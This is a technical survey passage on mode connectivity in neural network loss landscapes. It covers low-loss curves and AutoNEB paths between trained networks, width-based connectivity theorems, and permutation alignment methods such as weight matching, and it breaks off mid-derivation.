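Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. Two trained networks lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The straight line between them passes through the centre of the circle, where the loss is 1. A quadratic Bezier curve with its control point θ at (0, c) also connects them, and its mean loss is lowest when c is about 2.12. The mean loss along that curve is 0.02 and the highest is 0.05.

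This method minimises the mean loss along the curve, so it could leave a narrow peak. Garipov and colleagues therefore measured loss and error at 121 evenly spaced points. The table shows the highest test error on each path.

| Highest test error | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the two ends | 7.0% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 24.4% |
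| Straight line | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.6% | 98.8% |
| Bezier curve | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 26.1% |
| Two segments | 7.3% | 7.4% | 10.4% | 26.1% |

On two of the four straight lines, error rises to about the level of random guessing, which is 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. Error along the Bezier curves stays within two percentage points of the error at their ends. But test error more than doubles along the two-segment path for the Wide ResNet, even though every network measured on it labels all the training images correctly.

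A recurrent language model gave a similar result. Its test perplexity (a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word) was 79 at the ends, 616 at the worst point of the line and 84 at the worst point of the curve. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports the same contrast between line and curve for networks trained to solve physical equations. In *Flat oceans*, straight lines between independently trained networks had much larger barriers than those between networks that shared their early training.

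### Relaxing a chain of points

Draxler and colleagues used the nudged elastic band, a method that chemists use to find the lowest pass between two stable arrangements of a molecule. Their version, AutoNEB, works as follows:

1. Place a few points, called pivots, at equal distances along the straight line between the two trained networks.
2. Compute the loss gradient at each pivot, discard the part that points along the path, and move the pivot downhill with the rest. Without this correction, the pivots would slide down towards the ends and leave the highest stretch unmeasured.
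3. Space the pivots evenly again, and repeat step 2 many times.
4. Measure the loss at nine positions between each pair of neighbouring pivots, and add a pivot where it is much higher than the neighbours suggest.
5. Run 14 such cycles, lowering the learning rate as they go.

Step 4 matters because low loss at the pivots doesn't guarantee low loss between them. In the circle example, a path with a single pivot at (0, 1) has zero loss at the pivot and at both ends, but a loss of 0.25 halfway along each segment. Adding a pivot on the circle between each pair of neighbours lowers this to 0.02. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) reports that, in a network with a 136-dimensional weight space, the valleys curved so sharply that points between the pivots had much larger loss.

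AutoNEB can get stuck on a bad path, so Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks per architecture and looked for detours through other networks. If the path from network A to network B peaks at a loss of 0.02 and the path from B to C peaks at 0.03, then the path from A to C through B peaks at 0.03. They repeatedly replaced the worst paths with such detours.

| | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
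|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 1.089 | 1.155 | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so all these rises are small by comparison. The highest loss on the path generally falls as networks become wider and deeper, and Draxler and colleagues conclude that barriers shrink. But the highest loss falls partly because deeper networks have lower loss at the ends of the path. On CIFAR-100, the rise above the ends grew from under 0.07 in ResNet-8 to over 0.25 in ResNet-56.

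One proposed explanation for the low-loss paths is that the networks have spare capacity. If one weight changes slightly, the many others can adjust to compensate, and an extra neuron can stand in for another while that other neuron changes roles. A related conjecture is that all the low-loss solutions form a single connected region.

### From curves to volumes

More than one low-loss curve can connect the same two networks. When Garipov and colleagues trained two bent paths between one pair of VGG-16 networks, the bends ended up 29.6 apart, compared with 50 between the networks themselves. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) asked whether whole volumes of low loss connect trained networks.

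They built these volumes from simplexes, which are triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents. They kept the trained networks as fixed corners and added new corners one at a time, training each to lower the mean loss at five random points in the volume, with a small reward for enlarging the volume. Any point in the part spanned by the new corners can serve as the bend in a path between the trained networks.

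Benton and colleagues joined two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 through low-loss volumes with up to ten added corners. They sampled 25 networks from each volume, and all had a training accuracy above 98%. Adding an eleventh corner shrank the volume to about 10⁻⁴, from a maximum of 10⁵, so they estimated that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. They also joined seven trained networks through nine added corners.

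Ten dimensions is a modest lower bound for a network with millions of weights, because rescaling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights already gives one direction per neuron in which the function stays the same. The stronger finding is that several independently trained networks can be corners of the same flat-sided volume of low-loss networks. But sampling 25 networks could miss small patches of high loss, and the claim that all trained networks belong to one such volume goes well beyond the pairs and groups tested.

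### Moving one layer at a time

In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) doubt that the two original methods reliably join independent networks. Four AutoNEB runs on ResNet-20 gave peak training losses between 0.5 and 1.6, far above the 0.03 that Draxler and colleagues reported. The comparison is not quite fair, because Draxler and colleagues had improved their paths with detours through other networks.

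They also found that the example command for Garipov and colleagues' released code gives both training runs the same random seed, and therefore the same initial weights. The two VGG-16 networks it produced were closely related. When they applied the method to a pair with different seeds, the loss on the curve peaked above 1.15. The seed problem doesn't show that the published curves joined related networks, because it is in PyTorch code and Garipov and colleagues write that they ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow. The high barriers on the published straight lines don't show that the networks were unrelated either, since Frankle and colleagues found equally high barriers between runs from the same initialisation.

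Tian and colleagues' own method walks from one network to the other in thousands of small steps:

1. Move the weights of selected layers slightly towards the target network.
2. Rescale each of these layers to restore the original variance of its weights. Averaging two unrelated sets of weights with equal variance would otherwise halve it.
3. Train the network briefly until its loss is below a chosen threshold, then rescale again.
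4. Record the result as the next point on the path, and repeat.

The method usually starts moving the layers one after another, from input to output. When it moved all the layers of ResNet-18 together for the whole search, it hit a barrier and stopped.

Tian and colleagues repeated the search at least ten times for each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers: ResNet-18, DLA (another convolutional network) and CCT-7, a compact Transformer. Training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path. With more tuning and computation, they kept it below 0.006 on one ResNet-18 path. They also found paths for examples of seven other architectures, including MobileNet and EfficientNet. With a related procedure that first shrinks one network's weights, they joined networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay. They present this as new, but Garipov and colleagues had already credited Gotmare and colleagues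 with joining networks trained with different settings.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* extends the method to one pair of diffusion models, which generate images of flowers by gradually removing noise, and one pair of small models that match photographs with captions. The order in which layers move had to suit each architecture, and the retraining steps used Adam instead of SGD. Training loss along the path stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion models, where AutoNEB's path peaked at 0.17, and below 0.09 for the image-text models, where AutoNEB's path peaked at 6.69.

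In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) applied layer-by-layer search to small Transformers that add numbers modulo 97. They found a low-loss path between the two networks in all ten independently trained pairs they tested. Along these paths, the loss on all 9,409 possible sums never exceeded 0.0015 and accuracy never fell below 99.85%. They conjecture that the low-loss region for this task is a single connected piece, and they base an explanation of delayed generalisation on that conjecture.

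### What a path search can prove

If the loss stays low along a whole path, the path proves that the two networks at its ends are connected at that level of loss. The level matters because any two networks are connected if it is set high enough. For example, Tian and colleagues count a path between two CCT networks as a success although its loss peaked at 0.3, several times higher than on their other CCT paths.

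Success on many pairs makes a single region more plausible, but ten pairs are few. If one trained network in ten were cut off from all the others, the chance that none of the twenty networks in ten random pairs was cut off would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so ten successes would not be very surprising. The experiments also cover only networks that ordinary training finds. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that they do not imply a theorem about the whole sublevel set, which may contain solutions that SGD never reaches.

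Failing to find a low-loss path between two networks does not prove that none exists. AutoNEB, for example, failed to join the two CCT networks that layer-by-layer search later joined. A proof that two networks are disconnected must rule out every possible path. Draxler and colleagues give one for a two-neuron network that computes exclusive-or, showing that any path that swaps the neurons misclassifies an input at some point.

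### Whether retraining makes connection too easy

Tian and colleagues estimate that finding a ResNet-18 path with layer-by-layer search takes at least 3,584 epochs, compared with 30 to train each endpoint network. Without the retraining steps, the loss rose above 4. With this much training, the search might be able to connect any two networks.

Retraining doesn't change the loss surface, so it can't connect two separate low-loss regions. But it could make them appear connected by moving the network across a high-loss ridge between two recorded points. To check for this, Tian and colleagues measured the loss at 50 positions between each pair of consecutive points on a CCT path, and it stayed low. For the image-text models, they measured 20 positions per pair, and including these positions raised the maximum loss by less than 5.3%.

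The search could also stop at a good network near the target without reaching it. The diffusion path ended a short distance from the target, but the loss along the straight line across the remaining gap peaked at only 0.038, compared with 0.034 on the path itself.

Low error alone is not enough, because some low-error paths are trivial. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, multiply the weights of layer i by t and its biases by tⁱ. With n layers, this multiplies every output score by tⁿ, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. One can therefore shrink the first network almost to zero and grow the second from there, with no rise in error except at zero itself. But the loss rises substantially along the way, so Garipov and colleagues could distinguish these paths from the ones they had trained. (Whether networks along a trained curve compute different functions is the subject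 of a later section.)

Other measures can get worse even where training loss stays low. Test loss rose along Tian and colleagues' ResNet-18 paths, and the models in the middle of their diffusion-model path generally produced worse images than those at the ends. The paths still connect the networks at low training loss, but they don't show that the networks at the ends belong to one region of equally useful models.

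Even a valid path may reflect the size of weight space more than the effects of training. Benton and colleagues cite work by Skorokhodov and Burtsev, who searched the loss surface for chosen shapes and found them, including a cow. One control would be to try to join a good network to one trained to fit the training images but mislabel the test images. If that were just as easy, connectivity would be a consequence of fitting the training data, and would do little to explain why trained networks generalise. Another would be to run the search on networks too small to have a path, where it should fail. Ballard and colleagues came close to this second control when they used the elastic band on a network with three hidden neurons and found high barriers, which disappeared when they added more neurons.

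## Proofs that low-loss regions are connected

Showing that every pair of networks is connected requires a proof, because a path search only covers the pair it is run on. Most existing proofs use a trick that already works in the two-neuron example from the background section.

### A spare neuron makes the swap free

In that example, each neuron is written as a pair of its input weight and output weight. Swapping the neurons (1, 1) and (−1, −1) does not change the function on the inputs 1 and −1, but the loss on the straight line between the two orders peaks at 1.

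Other paths are better, but all of them reach a loss of at least 1/2, averaged over the two inputs. The first neuron's input weight has to get from 1 to −1, so at some point it is zero and the neuron outputs nothing. The other neuron can respond to only one of the two inputs. On the remaining input the network outputs 0 instead of 1 or −1, which is a squared error of 1 and a mean of at least 1/2. (A path that first shrinks the neuron's output weight to zero never exceeds 1/2.)

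Now add a third neuron whose output weight is zero.

| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 1. Give neuron 3 the input weight of neuron 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 2. Shift the output weight from neuron 1 to neuron 3 | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 3. Give neuron 1 the input weight of neuron 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 4. Shift the output weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
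| 5. Give neuron 2 the input weight of neuron 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 6. Shift the output weight from neuron 3 to neuron 2 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 7. Set neuron 3 back to zero | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Every step is a straight segment, and the network computes x at every point along it. The odd steps change only the input weight of an idle neuron, one whose output weight is zero. In the even steps, two neurons have the same input weight, so only the sum of their output weights affects the output. Halfway through step 2, for example, neurons 1 and 3 are both (1, ½).

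These moves are enough to reorder a network's neurons. To join networks that compute different functions, the proofs also use convexity. If every weight below the output layer stays fixed, the network's output is linear in the output weights, and the usual loss functions are convex in the output. Moving the output weights along a straight line therefore never raises the loss above the higher of its values at the two endpoints.

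### Barriers that shrink with width

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, describe a similar two-neuron example, in which any swap incurs a loss of at least 1/2. They also prove that barriers vanish as a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons gets wider. The theorem covers squared loss over the whole data distribution, not a training set. It limits each neuron's input weight vector to length 1 and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute output weights.

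The path between networks A and B goes through a small network with l neurons:

1. Compress A until l of its m neurons are idle. The other neurons get new output weights and may turn by an angle of up to α.
2. Set the idle neurons to the best possible l-neuron network.
3. Move the output weights in a straight line from the compressed A to the small network.
4. Do the same starting from B, and join the two halves at the small network.

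If A and B both have a loss of at most λ, the loss on this path is at most about

max{λ, e(l), δ_A, δ_B} + Cα

where e(l) is the loss of the best l-neuron network, δ_A and δ_B are the losses of the compressed networks, and C is a constant. Compression gets easier with width because the neurons' directions become crowded, and two neurons that point almost the same way can merge. With n inputs, the barrier shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/n). This guarantee is very weak for images, since halving the bound takes 2ⁿ times as many neurons.

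*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* extends the theorem to other losses, including cross-entropy for two classes. The improved rate for a fixed loss level, m^(−1/(n−1)), makes little difference when n is in the thousands. With a single input and no biases, neurons have only two possible directions, and the paper proves that four neurons are enough to remove the barrier. In practice, barriers appear to be far lower than the bounds. In experiments on artificial data, the loss rose by less than 0.00002 along the best path between each of 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 neurons.

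### More neurons than training examples

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that every sublevel set of the training loss is connected for networks of any depth whose first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, where N is the number of training examples. Any two such networks can therefore be joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds that of the worse one. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowers the requirement to N + 1 neurons.

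The theorem assumes that the network is fully connected, that its later layers get steadily narrower, and that no two training inputs are identical. It also assumes a strictly increasing activation function, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. For plain ReLU, the 2019 paper requires at least 2N neurons in every hidden layer.

The proof needs N + 1 neurons in the first layer because each neuron's outputs on the N training examples form a vector with N entries, and among N + 1 such vectors, at least one is a linear combination of the others. We can spread that neuron's output weights over the other neurons without changing the network's outputs on the training data. The proof then uses the idle neuron as a spare to change the first layer one neuron at a time until it matches the other network's first layer. The later layers then receive the same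 linearly independent inputs in both networks, a case for which Nguyen had already proved connectedness.

With only N neurons, the sublevel sets can be disconnected. In the two-neuron example, the neurons' outputs on the two inputs form a 2 × 2 matrix. For network A this is the identity matrix, with determinant 1. Swapping the neurons swaps the columns, so the determinant becomes −1. Along any continuous path between the two networks, the determinant must pass through zero, where the neurons' outputs are linearly dependent and the network cannot fit both examples. Nguyen's general counterexample works the same way but needs at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. For a classifier with ten classes, it therefore covers only hidden layers of ten neurons or fewer. It doesn't show that ordinary classifiers with hidden layers narrower than N + 1 have disconnected sublevel sets.

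The proof works for any labels, including random ones, because a layer this wide can memorise them. Connectedness at these widths therefore doesn't depend on the network learning a useful function. It also doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. Nguyen points out that gradient descent may still encounter saddle points or get stuck after a bad initialisation.

### The set of exact solutions

If a small teacher network produced the labels, we can describe all the solutions with zero loss. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) credits Sussmann with an early result of this kind from 1992. In a network with no redundant neurons, the function determines the weights, except that neurons can be reordered and signs can be flipped. A wider network has continuous families of solutions, because neurons can split, as described earlier, and merge again. Şimşek and colleagues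 describe the connected set that these families form.

Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, work out a special case completely. The teacher has M orthogonal ReLU neurons, the student has m neurons, all output weights are fixed at 1, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. In every exact solution, each student neuron is either zero or points in the same direction as one teacher neuron, and the lengths of the student neurons in each direction add up to the length of that teacher neuron. All points on the straight line between two solutions are exact solutions only if no student neuron changes from one teacher direction to another.

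If m is at least 2M − 1, four straight segments are enough to join any two solutions. For two solutions drawn at random from the whole set, two segments are enough with probability at least

1 − M(1 − 1/M²)^(m − 2M)

For a teacher with 4 neurons and a student with 100, this is about 98.9%. The result is one of the few theorems that give paths as simple as the two-segment ones found by Garipov and colleagues. However, SGD doesn't draw solutions at random. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, it tended to find solutions in which only a few neurons were large.

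A network can be much wider than its task requires and still have disconnected solutions. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues show this in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019). For any width h, they construct a data set that two neurons can fit perfectly, but on which the perfect solutions of an h-neuron network are disconnected.

Their data set has h + 2 inputs. The label equals ReLU of the first input minus ReLU of the second, and also the sum of ReLU over the other h inputs. One solution therefore uses two neurons, one with a negative output weight, and another uses all h neurons with positive output weights. On any path from the second solution to the first, an output weight must reach zero while the others are still positive, and no such network fits the data.

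This example doesn't contradict Nguyen's theorem, because the data set has more than three times as many examples as the network has neurons. It doesn't contradict Freeman and Bruna's result either, because the number of inputs grows with the width, so m^(−1/n) never becomes small. SGD may never find the h-neuron solution, but the example shows that a theorem for moderately wide networks must make assumptions about either the data or the solutions that training reaches.

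### Networks that survive losing half their neurons

Kuditipudi and colleagues assume that the solutions are ε-dropout stable. In a network with one hidden layer, this means that we can remove some half of the hidden neurons and rescale the rest by a common factor without raising the loss by more than ε. The name comes from the training method dropout, but the definition only requires that one suitable half exists. In a deeper network, the same must hold for every hidden layer when we remove neurons from that layer and all later hidden layers together.

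They prove that any two ε-dropout stable ReLU networks are connected by a path whose loss exceeds that of the worse network by at most ε. Suppose that A and B each have one hidden layer, and that the half of the neurons A needs and the half B needs are in different positions. The path then has five segments:

1. Move A's output weights in a straight line to the values they have after the removal. Half of the neurons are now idle.
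2. Give the idle neurons the input weights of the half that B needs.
3. Move the output weights in a straight line from A's half to B's half.
4. The neurons from A's half are now idle. Give them the input weights of B's other neurons.
5. Move the output weights in a straight line to those of the complete network B.

If A and B have losses of 0.02 and 0.03 and the removal adds at most 0.01 to each, the loss on the path never exceeds 0.04. If the two halves overlap, the neurons can be reordered without increasing the loss because some are idle, as in the three-neuron example.

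In step 3, the path moves from one function to the other. Halfway through this step, the network outputs the average of the two halves' outputs, and if the loss is convex, the loss of that average is never higher than that of the worse half. On the direct line from A to B, the weights themselves are averaged, which blends unrelated neurons.

In a deeper network, the loss is convex only in the last layer's weights. The proof therefore keeps two unconnected half-width networks side by side and switches from one to the other at the output. It clears the hidden layers one at a time from the top down, so the number of segments grows with depth.

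The path is simpler under a stronger assumption, noise stability, which means roughly that small random disturbances in one layer have little effect on later layers. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that the straight line from such a network to a copy with half its hidden units removed has low loss, which reduces the whole path to ten segments at any depth. The bound on the rise in loss grows with the number of layers to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the narrowest hidden layer's width.

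They tested the assumptions on two kinds of network. On handwritten digits, networks with three convolutional layers of 32 filters tended to be fairly dropout stable, although they were trained without dropout. For each network, this result comes from the best of 20 random choices of which filters to remove. On CIFAR-10, they joined two VGG-11 networks by a path on which training loss stayed fairly low. On the straight line between the networks, the loss reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%. But these networks were trained with dropout, which encourages the property that the theorem assumes. When VGG-11 was trained without dropout, the first few layers were less stable.

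The success of magnitude pruning doesn't show that a network is dropout stable. Pruning removes individual weights and retrains the rest, while a dropout-stable network must keep its loss low when whole neurons are removed and the rest are rescaled but not retrained.

### Deriving the property from training

Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, try to explain why trained networks would be dropout stable. In their main model, the output is the average of N neurons' contributions:

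ŷ(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ σ(x, wᵢ)

SGD minimises the squared loss and uses each training example only once. When N is large and the steps are small, the neurons behave almost like independent draws from a single distribution that changes during training. This is called the mean-field description. Averaging over half of a large random sample gives nearly the same answer as averaging over all of it.

Removing all but M neurons changes the loss by at most a term proportional to √(log M / M), plus a term that vanishes as the steps get smaller. The total number of neurons, N, hardly matters. Keeping 10,000 neurons instead of 100 makes the first term about seven times smaller. The construction of Kuditipudi and colleagues then gives a path of seven segments between two networks, with a barrier of order √(log N / N). The networks may have different starting distributions, training data and numbers of steps.

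Here dropout stability follows from training instead of being assumed. The result is also stronger than the path requires, because any half of the neurons will very probably work if we choose it without looking at the trained weights.

The theorem has several limitations:

- Its bound contains the factor e^(KT³), where K is an unspecified constant and T is the number of steps times the step size. A value of T = 1 was enough to get below 16% error on CIFAR-10, but without K we cannot turn the bound into a number.
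- Real training runs reuse their data many times.
- For deeper networks, the proof keeps the first and last layers at their random starting values and requires at least four layers. The barrier is then of order √((d + log N)/N), so each hidden layer must be much wider than the number of inputs d.

### Redundant weights and symmetry

A more general argument comes from singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* summarises how it applies to neural networks. Because networks have symmetries and redundant neurons, some small weight changes can leave the predictions unchanged to first order. This makes the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to small weight changes, degenerate. Good solutions then tend to form continuous sets instead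 of isolated points. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) also notes that networks with many spare weights often have high-dimensional sets of minima.

This explains why a solution has equally good neighbours, but not why two given solutions belong to the same set. In the two-neuron example, replacing the neuron (1, 1) with (c, 1/c) leaves the function unchanged for any positive c, and the other neuron can be rescaled in the same way. Networks A and B therefore each lie on a two-dimensional surface of exact solutions, but every path between the surfaces reaches a loss of at least 1/2.

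Continuous symmetries can still provide useful curves. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* credits Zhao and colleagues with deriving explicit connecting curves from them. For example, the curve (c, 1/c) takes the neuron (1, 1) to (2, ½) without changing its output, whereas the midpoint of the straight line, (1.5, 0.75), makes the output 12.5% too large. However, a curve built only from exact symmetries never changes the network's function, so it cannot join two networks that compute different functions.

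### Solutions from different optimisers

The theorems so far are mostly about the whole low-loss region, but an optimiser may reach only part of it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compare AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, with Muon, a newer one that evens out the singular values of each update. If AdamW converges with weight decay of strength λ, no weight in its solution is larger than 1/λ. For Muon, the same limit applies to each weight matrix's largest singular value.

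They prove that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the set of all exact solutions that obey each limit is connected if the network is wide enough. For Muon, at least 4P neurons are enough, where P is the number of different ways a neuron can divide the training examples into those that activate it and those that don't. The proof merges neurons that divide the examples in the same way and have output weights of the same sign. This leaves at most 2P active neurons, so at least half are idle and serve as spares. For AdamW, the required width is finite but has no explicit formula. An optimiser may reach only part of its set, and the theorem doesn't show that this part is connected.

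At small widths, different optimisers can reach zero-loss solutions that are not connected by a zero-loss path. Zhang and colleagues construct a data set on which, with two hidden neurons, the AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss set. Any path between them reaches a loss of at least 1/2.

They saw no such separation in small GPT-2 language models of 30 to 50 million weights. After aligning two models from the same optimiser, they trained a path with one bend between them, as Garipov and colleagues had done. The average barriers were 0.01 to 0.06 on five text collections, compared with 0.18 to 0.45 for straight lines between aligned models. On a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the loss was 3.51 and 3.48 at the ends and no more than 3.55 at the five points in between. The theorem covers neither Transformers nor models that don't fit their data exactly,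 so these paths are consistent with its general picture but don't test it.

### Proved widths and observed widths

The table shows what the theorems would require of a network for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each.

| | Networks covered | Requirement | For CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Bruna | One hidden layer | Bound shrinks as m^(−1/n) | 2³⁰⁷² times as many neurons to halve the bound |
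| Nguyen | Fully connected, any depth, narrowing layers | N + 1 neurons in the first layer | 50,001 neurons |
| Zhang and colleagues, for Muon | One hidden layer | 4P neurons | A number that can have thousands of digits |
| Shevchenko and Mondelli | Four or more layers, first and last untrained | Width much larger than d | Far more than 3,072 neurons per hidden layer |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Fully connected or convolutional, any depth | Half of the neurons are enough | No fixed width |

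Draxler and colleagues found low-loss paths between ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each of these networks has 274,000 weights, whereas a fully connected first layer of 50,001 neurons would have 154 million. The architectures also differ, and Nguyen says the 2019 results do not apply directly to the convolutional networks where others had observed such paths.

Only the theorem of Kuditipudi and colleagues comes close to covering networks of ordinary size, because it assumes a robustness that itself needs explaining. Its advantage is that we can measure ε on a particular pair of networks and check whether the barrier is as low as predicted. Shevchenko and Mondelli derive the robustness, but for an idealised form of training. The theorems of Nguyen and of Freeman and Bruna assume nothing about how training works, so they require enormously wide networks.

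The proofs also construct more complicated paths than experiments find. The constructed paths have up to 13 segments, or more in deep networks, and pass through networks in which many neurons are idle. Garipov and colleagues needed only one trained bend, and their method does not switch neurons off. Even where a theorem applies, its path may therefore differ greatly from the one a search finds.

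## When independently trained networks can be joined by a straight line

Unlike the paths in the last two sections, a straight line can't be adjusted once its two ends are fixed. But each network has many equivalent versions that differ only in neuron order, and an experimenter can choose which versions to connect.

### The permutation conjecture

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that reordering neurons is enough to remove the barrier. In their informal version, most networks that SGD finds belong to a set in which we can reorder each network's neurons so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two networks. The formal version applies only above some unspecified width. If the conjecture is true, most wide networks trained with SGD lie in one low-loss basin once we ignore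 neuron order.

The first experiments measured barriers without reordering any neurons. For networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the barrier was 0.02 on MNIST and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, it was between 0.84 and 0.90 on every data set with ten classes, close to the error rate of random guessing. In shallow networks, the barrier grew with width until the network was just large enough to fit the training data, then shrank. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly, and extra width made no difference in the deep networks.

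To test the conjecture directly, Entezari and colleagues searched for a good ordering of the neurons. They used simulated annealing, which tries random changes and gradually accepts fewer of those that make the result worse. This lowered the barriers for shallow networks on easy data sets but hardly lowered them for deeper networks.

They therefore added an indirect test, comparing pairs of independently trained networks with pairs made by shuffling the neurons of a single trained network, for which a perfect reordering certainly exists. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of pair had very similar barriers. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) point out in *Git Re-Basin* that this is weak evidence, because the barriers could look the same even if SGD found many different kinds of solution that no reordering can join.

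Entezari and colleagues also proved a theorem about two untrained networks, each with d inputs and one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons. For any given input of length √d, there is very probably a way to reorder one network's hidden neurons so that blending the networks' weights gives nearly the same output as blending their outputs. The difference is at most about h^(−1/(2d+4)). For digit images with 784 pixels, halving this bound takes 2¹⁵⁷² times as many neurons.

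### Matching neurons by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the random search with much faster algorithms. Their main one, weight matching, reorders network B to bring its weights as close as possible to network A's. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so minimising the distance between the two vectors is the same as maximising their dot product.

With one hidden layer, matching neurons is an assignment problem, like giving each worker one job when every worker-job pair has a score. Suppose network A has the neurons (3, 1) and (1, 2), and network B has (2, 3) and (2, 1), where the first number is the input weight and the second is the output weight. The score for matching a neuron in A with one in B is the product of their input weights plus the product of their output weights.

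| | B's first neuron | B's second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A's first neuron | 9 | 7 |
| A's second neuron | 8 | 4 |

Weight matching swaps B's neurons because that assignment scores 7 + 8 = 15, while the other scores 9 + 4 = 13 despite containing the best single pair. The swap reduces the squared distance between the networks from 7 to 3. Standard algorithms solve such assignment problems efficiently even for wide layers.

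In a deeper network, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the layers next to it. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They settle for an approximation:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer ℓ and keep the order of all the other layers fixed.
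3. Score every pair of neurons from A and B by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights. The matrix of scores is W_ℓᴬ P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ, where the P's are the current reorderings of the neighbouring layers.
4. Solve the assignment problem and reorder layer ℓ accordingly.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all the hidden layers until nothing changes.

The procedure takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. The paper also tests activation matching, which pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training examples, and a method that trains the reordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. Training the reordering gave only slightly better results than the other two methods and was far slower.

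On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching gave the first straight path with no barrier between independently trained ResNets, but the networks had to be very wide. Ito and colleagues put the necessary width at 32 times the usual one for ResNet-20 and four times for VGG-16. Making every layer 32 times wider multiplies the number of weights by about 1,000, so the widened ResNet-20 has roughly 280 million weights for 50,000 training images. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67% for a ResNet-50 of ordinary width.

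Ainsworth and colleagues list other failures:

- networks in the early stages of training
- VGG networks on MNIST
- fully connected digit networks trained with SGD at too low a learning rate, or with Adam at too high a one
- ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture whose layers allow surprisingly few reorderings.

These failures don't refute the conjecture, because a better ordering of the units might exist. ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ equivalent orderings, and Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width. They also constructed two small networks that no reordering can join by a low-loss line. SGD did not find these solutions, so the conjecture doesn't cover them, but they show that linear connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

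### Lost variance at the midpoint

Two years before *Git Re-Basin*, Singh and Jaggi tried to join ordinary ResNets with a more flexible alignment method, which could match one neuron to a weighted mixture of several. The network midway between two ResNet-18 networks reached only 77% accuracy, compared with over 93% for the original two. Jordan and colleagues explain both this failure and the later success by what happens to the signals inside an averaged network.

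Consider a neuron in the first layer whose input sum is X₁ in one network and X₂ in the other. At the midpoint, its sum is their average. If X₁ and X₂ vary equally across images and have correlation r, the variance of the average is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + r) Var(X₁)

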